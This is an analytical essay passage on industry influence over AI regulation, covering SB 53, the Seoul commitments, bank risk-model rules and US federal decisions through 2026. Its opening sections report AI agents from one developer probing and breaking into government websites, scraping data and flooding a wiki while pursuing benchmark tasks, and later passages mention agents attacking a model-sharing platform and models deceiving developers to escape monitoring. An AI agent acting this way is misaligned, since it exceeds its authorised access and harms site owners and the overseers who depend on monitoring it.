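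In the United States, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had accessed websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and data from the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. Accounts differ on who discovered this. Görgen writes that OpenAI had not noticed the intrusions and that Transluce, an independent research lab, found them. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report for the Associated Press that OpenAI found the activity in its own continuing review, but also that Transluce had found fresh details of agents' activity on government sites and brought them to the company, so both could have contributed. OpenAI said the agents had reached only public information at the SEC, while Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, describe the access to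 both agencies' sites as unauthorised.

Transluce's role is clearer in a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, traced more than 200,000 requests that the site received on 17 June. The AI agents seem to have been trying to answer a public benchmark question about school statistics, and nothing suggests that anyone had asked them to hack. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. The department then checked and found no effect on its website or databases.

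Outsiders could find these events because the agents left traces on computers that OpenAI did not control. The Transluce team used a Portuguese web archive and a public service that scans web addresses. Another group, led by the Nightingale Collective, found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The group rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Asymmetric, a security startup, found that agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites, including the FBI's crime statistics site. Smalley reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026) that Asymmetric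 had begun looking only days earlier.

A government with competent investigators could presumably have done the same. None of these accounts credits CAISI with a discovery, although one of the affected agencies belonged to its parent department. CAISI's announced agreements are about evaluating models, so this isn't a failure by its standards. But it suggests that officials had put most of their effort into information that developers control, and little into public traces outside developers' control.

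Public traces also limit what outsiders can learn. Cable and colleagues could not work out the purpose of some requests without seeing the agents' reasoning, which only the developer has. They also declined to attribute a similar attempt on Canada's national archive to OpenAI with confidence. If an agent misbehaved entirely within its developer's network, outsiders would have no traces to find, and probably only employees would know. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned managers about inadequate monitoring of models during tests, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. As far as anyone has reported, no official learned of the warnings in time to act on them.

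OpenAI was under little legal pressure to do better. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. OpenAI's new reporting rules are voluntary.

The incidents show dependence but not cultural capture. Albanese lacked the information for three months, and a much more suspicious prime minister would have been no better off. Once he had it, he rebuked the company in public and did not repeat its account of itself or make excuses for it.

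### Evidence from public comments

Wagner's theory suggests that officials might find some independent help outside the industry, since the problem begins when everyone else stops taking part. In the United States, anyone can submit written comments when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November 2026 study by four researchers at the University of Washington, examined what evidence people supply in these comments.

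The team collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related federal consultations run by ten agencies. They dropped attachments shorter than two pages, mass campaigns and near-duplicates, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to identify every source the commenters cited, and compared businesses with other groups, adjusting for comment length.

Comments from businesses contained less technical material than those from most other groups, though they should have contained more if businesses were flooding agencies with it. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Only individuals cited less than businesses. The researchers conclude that comments alone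 provide little evidence of information capture in AI policy.

That conclusion is reasonable for citations, but the method is poorly suited to testing Wagner's theory. Her mechanism depends on volume, and the study adjusts for length and leaves out reports attached to comments, which is where a company would probably put most of its material. The flood of information she describes also includes meetings, calls and petitions that never appear in a comment file. And a comment with few sources can be harder to check than one with many, because the official has only the company's word. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the documented argument to the associations that represent them.

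Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Just over half of the organisations and people in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them, including 13 civil society organisations, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. But 64 per cent of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The researchers treat this as something to investigate further, and the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

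The study measures what people send to agencies, not what officials do with it. Former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said in a survey that they value comments with data and technical recommendations. But research on 854 federal rules, which the Washington team cites, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect a rule in court.

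Comments are therefore useful independent evidence on matters that people outside the companies can study, such as how released models behave or what existing law requires. Officials can check a developer's account against them, and commenters do not need the developer's permission to speak. Comments are much less help with unreleased models and internal incidents. In August 2026, for example, even a university researcher who could cite every relevant paper had no way of knowing what OpenAI's security team had just written about Medicare.

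## Official use of developers' terms, thresholds and safety plans

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic had published such a plan in September 2023, and several rivals had followed. Officials who write rules for a new industry often borrow its concepts because few others exist. These concepts can carry the industry's assumptions, so developers may influence officials without meeting them.

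Officials can take on developers' assumptions by adopting their terms, because a term such as "safety" can define what counts as the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven AI model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, for words connected with different harms. Developers regularly discussed hate speech, illegal content, cyberattacks, weapons and factual errors, but paid much less attention to chatbot addiction or to deskilling, in which people lose abilities that they hand over to AI. An official who adopted the companies' list of safety risks would leave out addiction and deskilling without deciding that they were unimportant. But Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest that companies concentrate on some harms partly because the law already covers them, which would mean that policy influences developers too.

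When officials adopt a measure, it determines what they count. When Anthropic announced its 2023 plan, it compared the plan to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) rejects the comparison between crash tests and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), because a model's score does not indicate how it will behave in use. Officials may therefore learn little about harm from a rule that requires a good score. Finally, a template determines what a company must do, and California's law is the clearest example in frontier AI.

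### Banks' internal risk models

Bank regulators had already tried building rules on an industry's own methods. In 1996 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors behind the international capital accords, let banks use their own value-at-risk models (the ones whose academic prestige Kwak thought had swayed officials) to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. The main formula was:

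capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × (average VaR over the previous 60 trading days)

VaR (value at risk) was the ten-day loss expected to be exceeded only one time in a hundred. Regulators added a safety margin by multiplying it by k, normally 3. Supervisors compared each model's one-day estimates with about 250 days of results. With a sound model, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of those days. Up to four such days left k at 3, while ten or more raised it to 4.

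Suppose a bank's model gives an average VaR of $100 million, so the bank needs $300 million of capital. A more optimistic model that gives $70 million cuts this to $210 million. If the new model fails the check badly, k rises from 3 to 4 and the bank needs $280 million, which is still less than before. A supervisor could refuse to approve the model, but she would have to challenge the bank's experts on their own subject. VaR also ignored the size of losses beyond the 1 per cent line, and the Basel Committee later replaced it with a measure that counts them.

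A developer that tests its own models has a similar conflict of interest. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged "a temptation to make the tests too easy" and said this was why changes to the company's plan needed board approval. The bank supervisors had 250 results a year to check, but catastrophes are so rare that a developer could underestimate the chance of one for years before anything proved it wrong.

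### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic called its plan a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous they could be, with stricter precautions at each higher level. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause training more powerful ones. Anthropic also assured customers that the policy would not affect current uses of its Claude models.

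Some of the ideas in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came from outside the company. Anthropic loosely based the policy's AI safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and it credited the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR) with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that inspired the policy. ARC Evals was not entirely separate from the industry, however, since it had tested models with the cooperation of Anthropic and OpenAI.

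The British government adopted the idea around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, calling it "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the government, welcomed this and said that every frontier developer should adopt such a policy. British officials now expected the whole industry to follow one company's practice, but they had not made it compulsory. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

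Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would say at what point a severe risk became intolerable and how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The governments added a deadline, a common outline and companies from several more countries. They let each company set its own thresholds, although governments could offer their views, and they set no penalty for breaking the commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Amazon, the South Korean company NAVER and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

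### California makes the plans compulsory

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The 2024 bill would have required developers to install a way to shut their models down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee compliance. Large parts of the technology industry fought it, as AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and appointed a group of experts to advise him.

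Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed many of the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first US state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. In the bill's text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislators credited the major developers with having already made publishing safety plans "an industry best practice", but wrote that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

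| | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic pauses training | Company does not develop or deploy the model | Company may not release a model that poses unreasonable risk | Company follows its own plan |
| Outside checks | None required by law | Company explains what part outsiders play | Compulsory audits | Company explains how it uses outside testers |
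| Legal penalty | None | None | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. The law lists ten subjects that the plan must cover, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft, but the company largely decides what to promise on each. If its safeguards fall behind, continuing to train a model could break the law if the company had promised to stop, but probably not if it had promised only to "review the situation."

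A company may also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest possible fine for a single violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

California officials changed some of what they borrowed. The first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and counted only harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. The state's definition therefore covers many disasters that Anthropic's examples did not.

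The law also adds duties that were not in the Seoul template. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and they may not make materially false statements about such risks. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

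The focus on catastrophe still limits what officials will hear about. The law's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A chatbot that made millions of pupils worse at writing would not trigger an incident report. An agent that broke into a government health portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, very probably would not either.

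### The 10^26 threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same number. A training run of this size takes a huge number of specialised chips, so the rule does not affect small companies and most universities. A developer can also estimate before training whether the rule will apply, which it could not do if the law covered only models that turned out to be dangerous.

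But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a worrying ability, and a better training method then cuts this to a quarter. The next model could reach the same ability with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the legal threshold, and its developer would not have to publish a risk assessment for it. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models, even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

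California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, with advice from academics, the open-source community and government as well as industry, but it can only recommend changes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reproduces a letter from the bill's supporters describing a version that would have let the attorney general update the definition by regulation. The whistleblower protection is better designed in this respect, because it also covers risks from a frontier developer's smaller models.

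It is hard to argue that adopting the threshold favours leading developers as a group, because it puts the duties on them and exempts the startups that David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to harm. But if the number becomes outdated and officials don't update it, the leading developers will benefit, whoever first proposed it.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had already begun to use the term. Trump and industry executives signed the voluntary AI safety commitment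 at the White House on the same day as the order.

Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" only partly fits the pattern of officials adopting an industry's promotional language. Trump had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He gave his followers on Truth Social, his social network, a choice between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order also defines the term differently from developers. It applies "super intelligence" to everything that federal law already defines as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for a human purpose. That definition would probably cover a government spam filter.

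The order has changed little in law so far. It exempts existing rules and contracts, and gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider. Agencies have mostly complied, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on some departments' websites. Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use the new term only for models at or near superintelligence. His distinction matters because several developers warn specifically about such models, and an official who calls every system "super intelligence" has no separate word for them.

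### Studies of industry framing

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is the broadest attempt to document industry language in AI policy. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and six co-authors counted 249 cases of capture in 100 news articles and classified them using a list of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology. They also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in a race, came next.

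One of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", is close to cultural capture. It covers officials who repeat positions that industry favours while ignoring or dismissing others. It appeared most often with arguments about economic competitiveness, which accompanied it in eight articles. News stories are weak evidence for it, because they seldom report what else an official considered, and because politicians complained about red tape long before AI companies existed. Birhane and her co-authors say their results do not measure how much capture occurs and cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

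In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that developers can use evaluations and safety plans to steer officials away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, but they also describe the science of evaluation as "nascent", which becomes a reason for governments to fund research and wait. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in response to SB 1047 that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

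The two claims are compatible up to a point. A test can be good enough to tell a company when to take extra care but too crude to write into a law that would take years to amend. The argument becomes self-serving if a company relies on its tests when the results are reassuring and stresses their weaknesses only when someone proposes a law. McCandlish, at least, had said openly that Anthropic could never be sure its tests caught everything. Yew and Judge's paper is more convincing on how the language could delay regulation than on whether it did. They do not claim that such methods are useless or that developers are insincere.

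An error by the European Parliament's archive unit resembles the copied mistakes that can reveal where an official's belief came from. The unit's documents stated that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model follows them, which no training method can guarantee. The archivists presumably got this description from Anthropic or its publicity, but they do not write AI law, and nothing suggests that the error reached people who do.

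### Where the ideas came from and what they cost

Shared language can simply reflect expertise. Developers and the people who test their models know the most about what the tests can detect, and officials who invented their own terms would probably write worse rules. Some of the ideas in SB 53 also came from outside the companies. Three civil society groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In their letter, supporters traced parts of the required plans to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the whistleblower rules to the governor's expert group.

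Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of that group's three leaders, later became Anthropic's global affairs chief. He took the job at least six months after the group reported, and his co-leaders, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, were academics, so his appointment is weak evidence of why the group favoured transparency.

The history of the two bills also counts against cultural capture as the main explanation for SB 53's weakness. Wiener wrote both bills, and the legislature had passed the stricter one a year earlier. Newsom's veto of that bill gave Wiener and his colleagues a reason to settle for a weaker one even if they hadn't adopted the industry's outlook. Newsom's reasons are harder to judge. He said that regulation should rest on evidence and adapt as the technology changed. Amodei had argued something similar, but a cautious governor might have reached that view independently.

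A borrowed rule is stronger evidence of industry influence if it saves developers money or trouble. Yew and Judge's clearest example is the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the Act, arguing that such software was essential to innovation. The final Act exempts free and open-source AI systems except in certain cases, such as high-risk uses. The exemption could save a large company a good deal of work, but it also helps academics and volunteers, who had their own reasons to want it.

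SB 53 does impose new burdens, though small ones for companies that already had a safety plan. Its supporters called its requirements "minimal" compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, and the California State Assembly committee's analysis described its approach as "very light-touch". Eight business and trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed it. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that companies were divided over the bill and that Anthropic was an early supporter. For a developer with a detailed plan, most of the new burden is that it can no longer ignore the plan and that employees can report the company to the state.

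How serious that drawback is depends on what companies promise from now on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. SB 53 does not require developers to make such a commitment or to keep it in the next version of their plans, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to drop it. But the law does require them to publish and justify material changes, so anyone can check whether the plans have become vaguer since January 2026 and whether California's officials object when they do.

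## United States policy decisions, 2023 to 2026

Federal officials have powers over frontier AI that California lacks, such as controlling exports. Developers rarely agreed on how officials should use those powers. Some wanted few rules, some wanted regulation or a slower pace, and others wanted companies to set their own standards, so a decision that suited Meta might not suit Anthropic. Because the companies put many of their requests in writing, anyone can compare those requests with what officials decided, and often with what the officials had believed beforehand.

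### Promises and reports under Biden

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing the most capable models. Microsoft proposed licences in a policy paper the same month. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, and Anthropic suggested that developers should report large training runs to the government.

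The White House began with voluntary promises. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have both staff and outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The order also dealt with privacy, discrimination and job losses, and most of it applied to the government itself, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

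The July promises suited companies that wanted to set their own standards. But officials did not adopt OpenAI and Microsoft's boldest idea, a licensing requirement, which would have needed an act of Congress. The reporting duty was close to Anthropic's suggestion, while the sections on discrimination and jobs reflected Democratic priorities that did not need to come from developers. An administration short of expertise and congressional votes would probably have done much the same without cultural capture.

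### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Developers split over SB 1047, the California bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic had asked for changes in July, mainly to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm occurred. After legislators adopted some of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

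Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some uses. A year later he signed SB 53, which also puts most of its duties on developers of the largest models. Either he had changed his mind or that objection was not decisive in his veto.

Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor can worry about driving those companies away without admiring their executives or sharing their view of risk. Prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. Economic interest and successful lobbying explain the veto better than cultural capture does, although Newsom could also have absorbed some of the companies' arguments.

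### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump promised voters in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told senior officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The earlier promise is good evidence that the revocation came from prior ideology or party politics, although it does not show who first persuaded him.

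The White House then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 replies. Several developers sent submissions in March 2025, and the plan came out in July.

| Request in March 2025 | Made by | Result in the July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, but no law is overridden |
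| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No copyright provision |
| Test models for national security risks | Anthropic | CAISI gets this job |
| Tighten controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Stricter enforcement |
| Support openly released models | Meta | Government encouragement |
| Supply more power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Faster permits |

The plan contained something each company had asked for. That is weak evidence of capture, because the companies had requested so many different things that almost any plan would have matched some of them. The lack of a copyright provision is more informative, because a ruling that developers could freely train on copyrighted work would have been worth a great deal to them, and Trump evidently sympathised. He said at the plan's launch that they could not be expected to pay for every article.

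Other parts of the plan, such as a campaign against "woke" AI, came from the administration's own politics. Although the plan included the testing Anthropic wanted, it is more consistent with a president who wanted fast growth and accepted the industry's help than with a White House that had come to share Anthropic's worries about catastrophic risk.

### The 99 to 1 vote and later attempts at pre-emption

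In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium was closer to what OpenAI and Google wanted than the later Action Plan was. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in The New York Times that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, though some of the 99 still wanted Congress to override the states. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, had tried to save it with a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and artists. He voted for removal after that compromise collapsed.

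Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and Tennessee's senators had to consider their state's musicians. Electoral politics and loyalty to the states explain the moratorium's defeat well. Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, but nothing suggests that senators needed its help to learn of their governors' objections.

Supporters of pre-emption kept trying, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Trump then signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' broadband money at risk. In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework that it hoped to turn into legislation. The administration wanted it to supersede state laws to "win the AI race", according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026).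 The framework offered no new regulator in return. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* still listed it as a proposal that summer.

Industry's influence is easier to see in the repeated attempts than in their results. The same proposal appeared in four forms within a year, and the White House promoted it even after nearly every senator had voted against it. Trump's general dislike of regulation could explain this persistence, as could lobbying by the companies that wanted the proposal. Amodei also wanted a single national standard, but he wanted it to include duties.

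### Orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026

The administration became more cautious in 2026 after Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials and business leaders. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to review the most capable models. Trump delayed signing it after pushback from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed in June allowed 30 days for voluntary reviews.

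This is the best-documented federal shift towards what some in the industry wanted, with a dated draft, a dated final text and a named objector. It comes fairly close to Carpenter's standard of proof, but it lacks a testable account of why the public needed 90 days instead of 30, and evidence that the objections decided the matter. It isn't a good example of cultural capture, because Sacks was an investor with well-known views who pressed them openly.

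The government also overruled two leading developers about their own products, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In June the government imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model before release at officials' request. Both companies called the moves excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Officials who had adopted these companies' view of the risks would probably not have gone so far.

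Developers then asked for a more predictable system. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, in which an independent regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A draft order along these lines stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected in public, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

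Smaller developers had less access to these discussions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the largest companies met officials at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept its rulebook private. A private rulebook gives the companies that attended the meeting an advantage, regardless of what the officials there believed.

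### The race with China

The administration's usual argument against regulation is that it would help China. The administration reasons that advanced AI will bring military and economic power and that Chinese developers are close behind, so any rule that slows American companies could let China take the lead. The Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance". When the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over matters such as government approval of models.

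The argument depends on how much a particular rule slows developers. If the best American models are six months ahead, delaying each release by 90 days would halve the lead that customers see, while a 30-day delay would cut it by a sixth. Neither delay would stop a developer from training its next model in the meantime, so the lead inside the laboratories might not shrink. The argument is much stronger against a long pause in training, unless China pauses too.

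AI companies have cited competition with China to support the different policies each wanted. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI gave it as a reason to override state laws and allow training on copyrighted work. Anthropic gave it as a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia opposed those restrictions, arguing that they would push China to build its own chip industry and that American technology should remain the world's standard.

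The reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip is the best candidate for cognitive capture in the federal record. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling the chip to China without a licence. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that licences were coming. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. His reasoning was close to Huang's and in tension with the Action Plan, which promised stricter enforcement of export controls.

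Even here there are other explanations. Officials said the sales were part of trade talks aimed at getting rare-earth magnets from China, and the government later negotiated a share of the revenue. Lutnick may also have found the argument convincing on its merits. Anthropic criticised the decision at the time, so officials knew another part of the industry disagreed.

Trump and many members of Congress from both parties had treated China as a rival long before he met AI executives. He did not need to learn the language of a race from developers, though they could help him apply it to AI. By September 2026, some developers wanted him to stop using that language.

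### Developers ask for room to slow down

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asking for the government's help with international coordination. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story, also lists Musk among those asking for more government oversight.

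Companies that agree with their competitors to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), the developers had for weeks called this the biggest obstacle to working together on safety. They wanted permission to coordinate and, in some cases, rules that would bind everyone.

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against frontier developers if they tried to slow development. Five days later, he promised an "AI Force" and said he would not hinder the industry's growth (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*).

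Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. This contradicts Sacks's 2025 accusation that Anthropic was seeking rules for its own advantage, because a single rule could hardly both enrich Anthropic and ruin it.

Some of Trump's own staff disagreed with him, and aides had reportedly urged him to announce AI regulations in a prime-time address (Raw Story, *'Traitors beware': Trump goes berserk at dire calls to address existential threat*, 2026). Zuckerberg had reportedly advised him against the standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Trump called Huang that Monday while Huang was recording a podcast, and the two agreed on air that people were too alarmed about AI.

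Trump took advice on regulation from Huang and Zuckerberg, and the easiest explanation is that he listened to the executives who agreed with him. He had resisted AI oversight for most of his term. Taking their advice can look like the influence of personal ties, but he had also heard the opposing case. Altman had met him the week before, at the Republican convention in Dallas, and some of Trump's aides wanted regulation.

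### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump invited AI executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September. Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed the Accord with him. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

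- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed

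If an agent breaks into a government website during a test, the first layer, the monitor, should detect it. If the monitor misses it, the internal team or the auditor might discover that the monitor is faulty, and the board committee should then insist on a repair. But the Accord never requires anyone to tell the website's owner, so it would not have required OpenAI to inform Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner.

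Banks use a similar arrangement, with risk managers, internal and outside auditors, and a board committee above them. Many had all of these before the 2008 financial crisis. These checks can catch mistakes that nobody at the company wants, but they are weaker against a risk the whole company has decided to take, because the board that oversees the checks also answers to shareholders.

The executives also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like a soft antitrust waiver, but that the administration could still use antitrust enforcement as a threat. This is plausible, because a voluntary pact does not change antitrust law. Companies can discuss how to make models safer as long as Trump approves, but they have no protection if they agree to build them more slowly.

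Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both men could support self-regulation, although only Amodei wanted laws to follow. The text leaves room for later laws. Of the three industry positions, the Accord best fits letting companies set their own standards, but it also gave those who wanted few rules most of what they hoped for.

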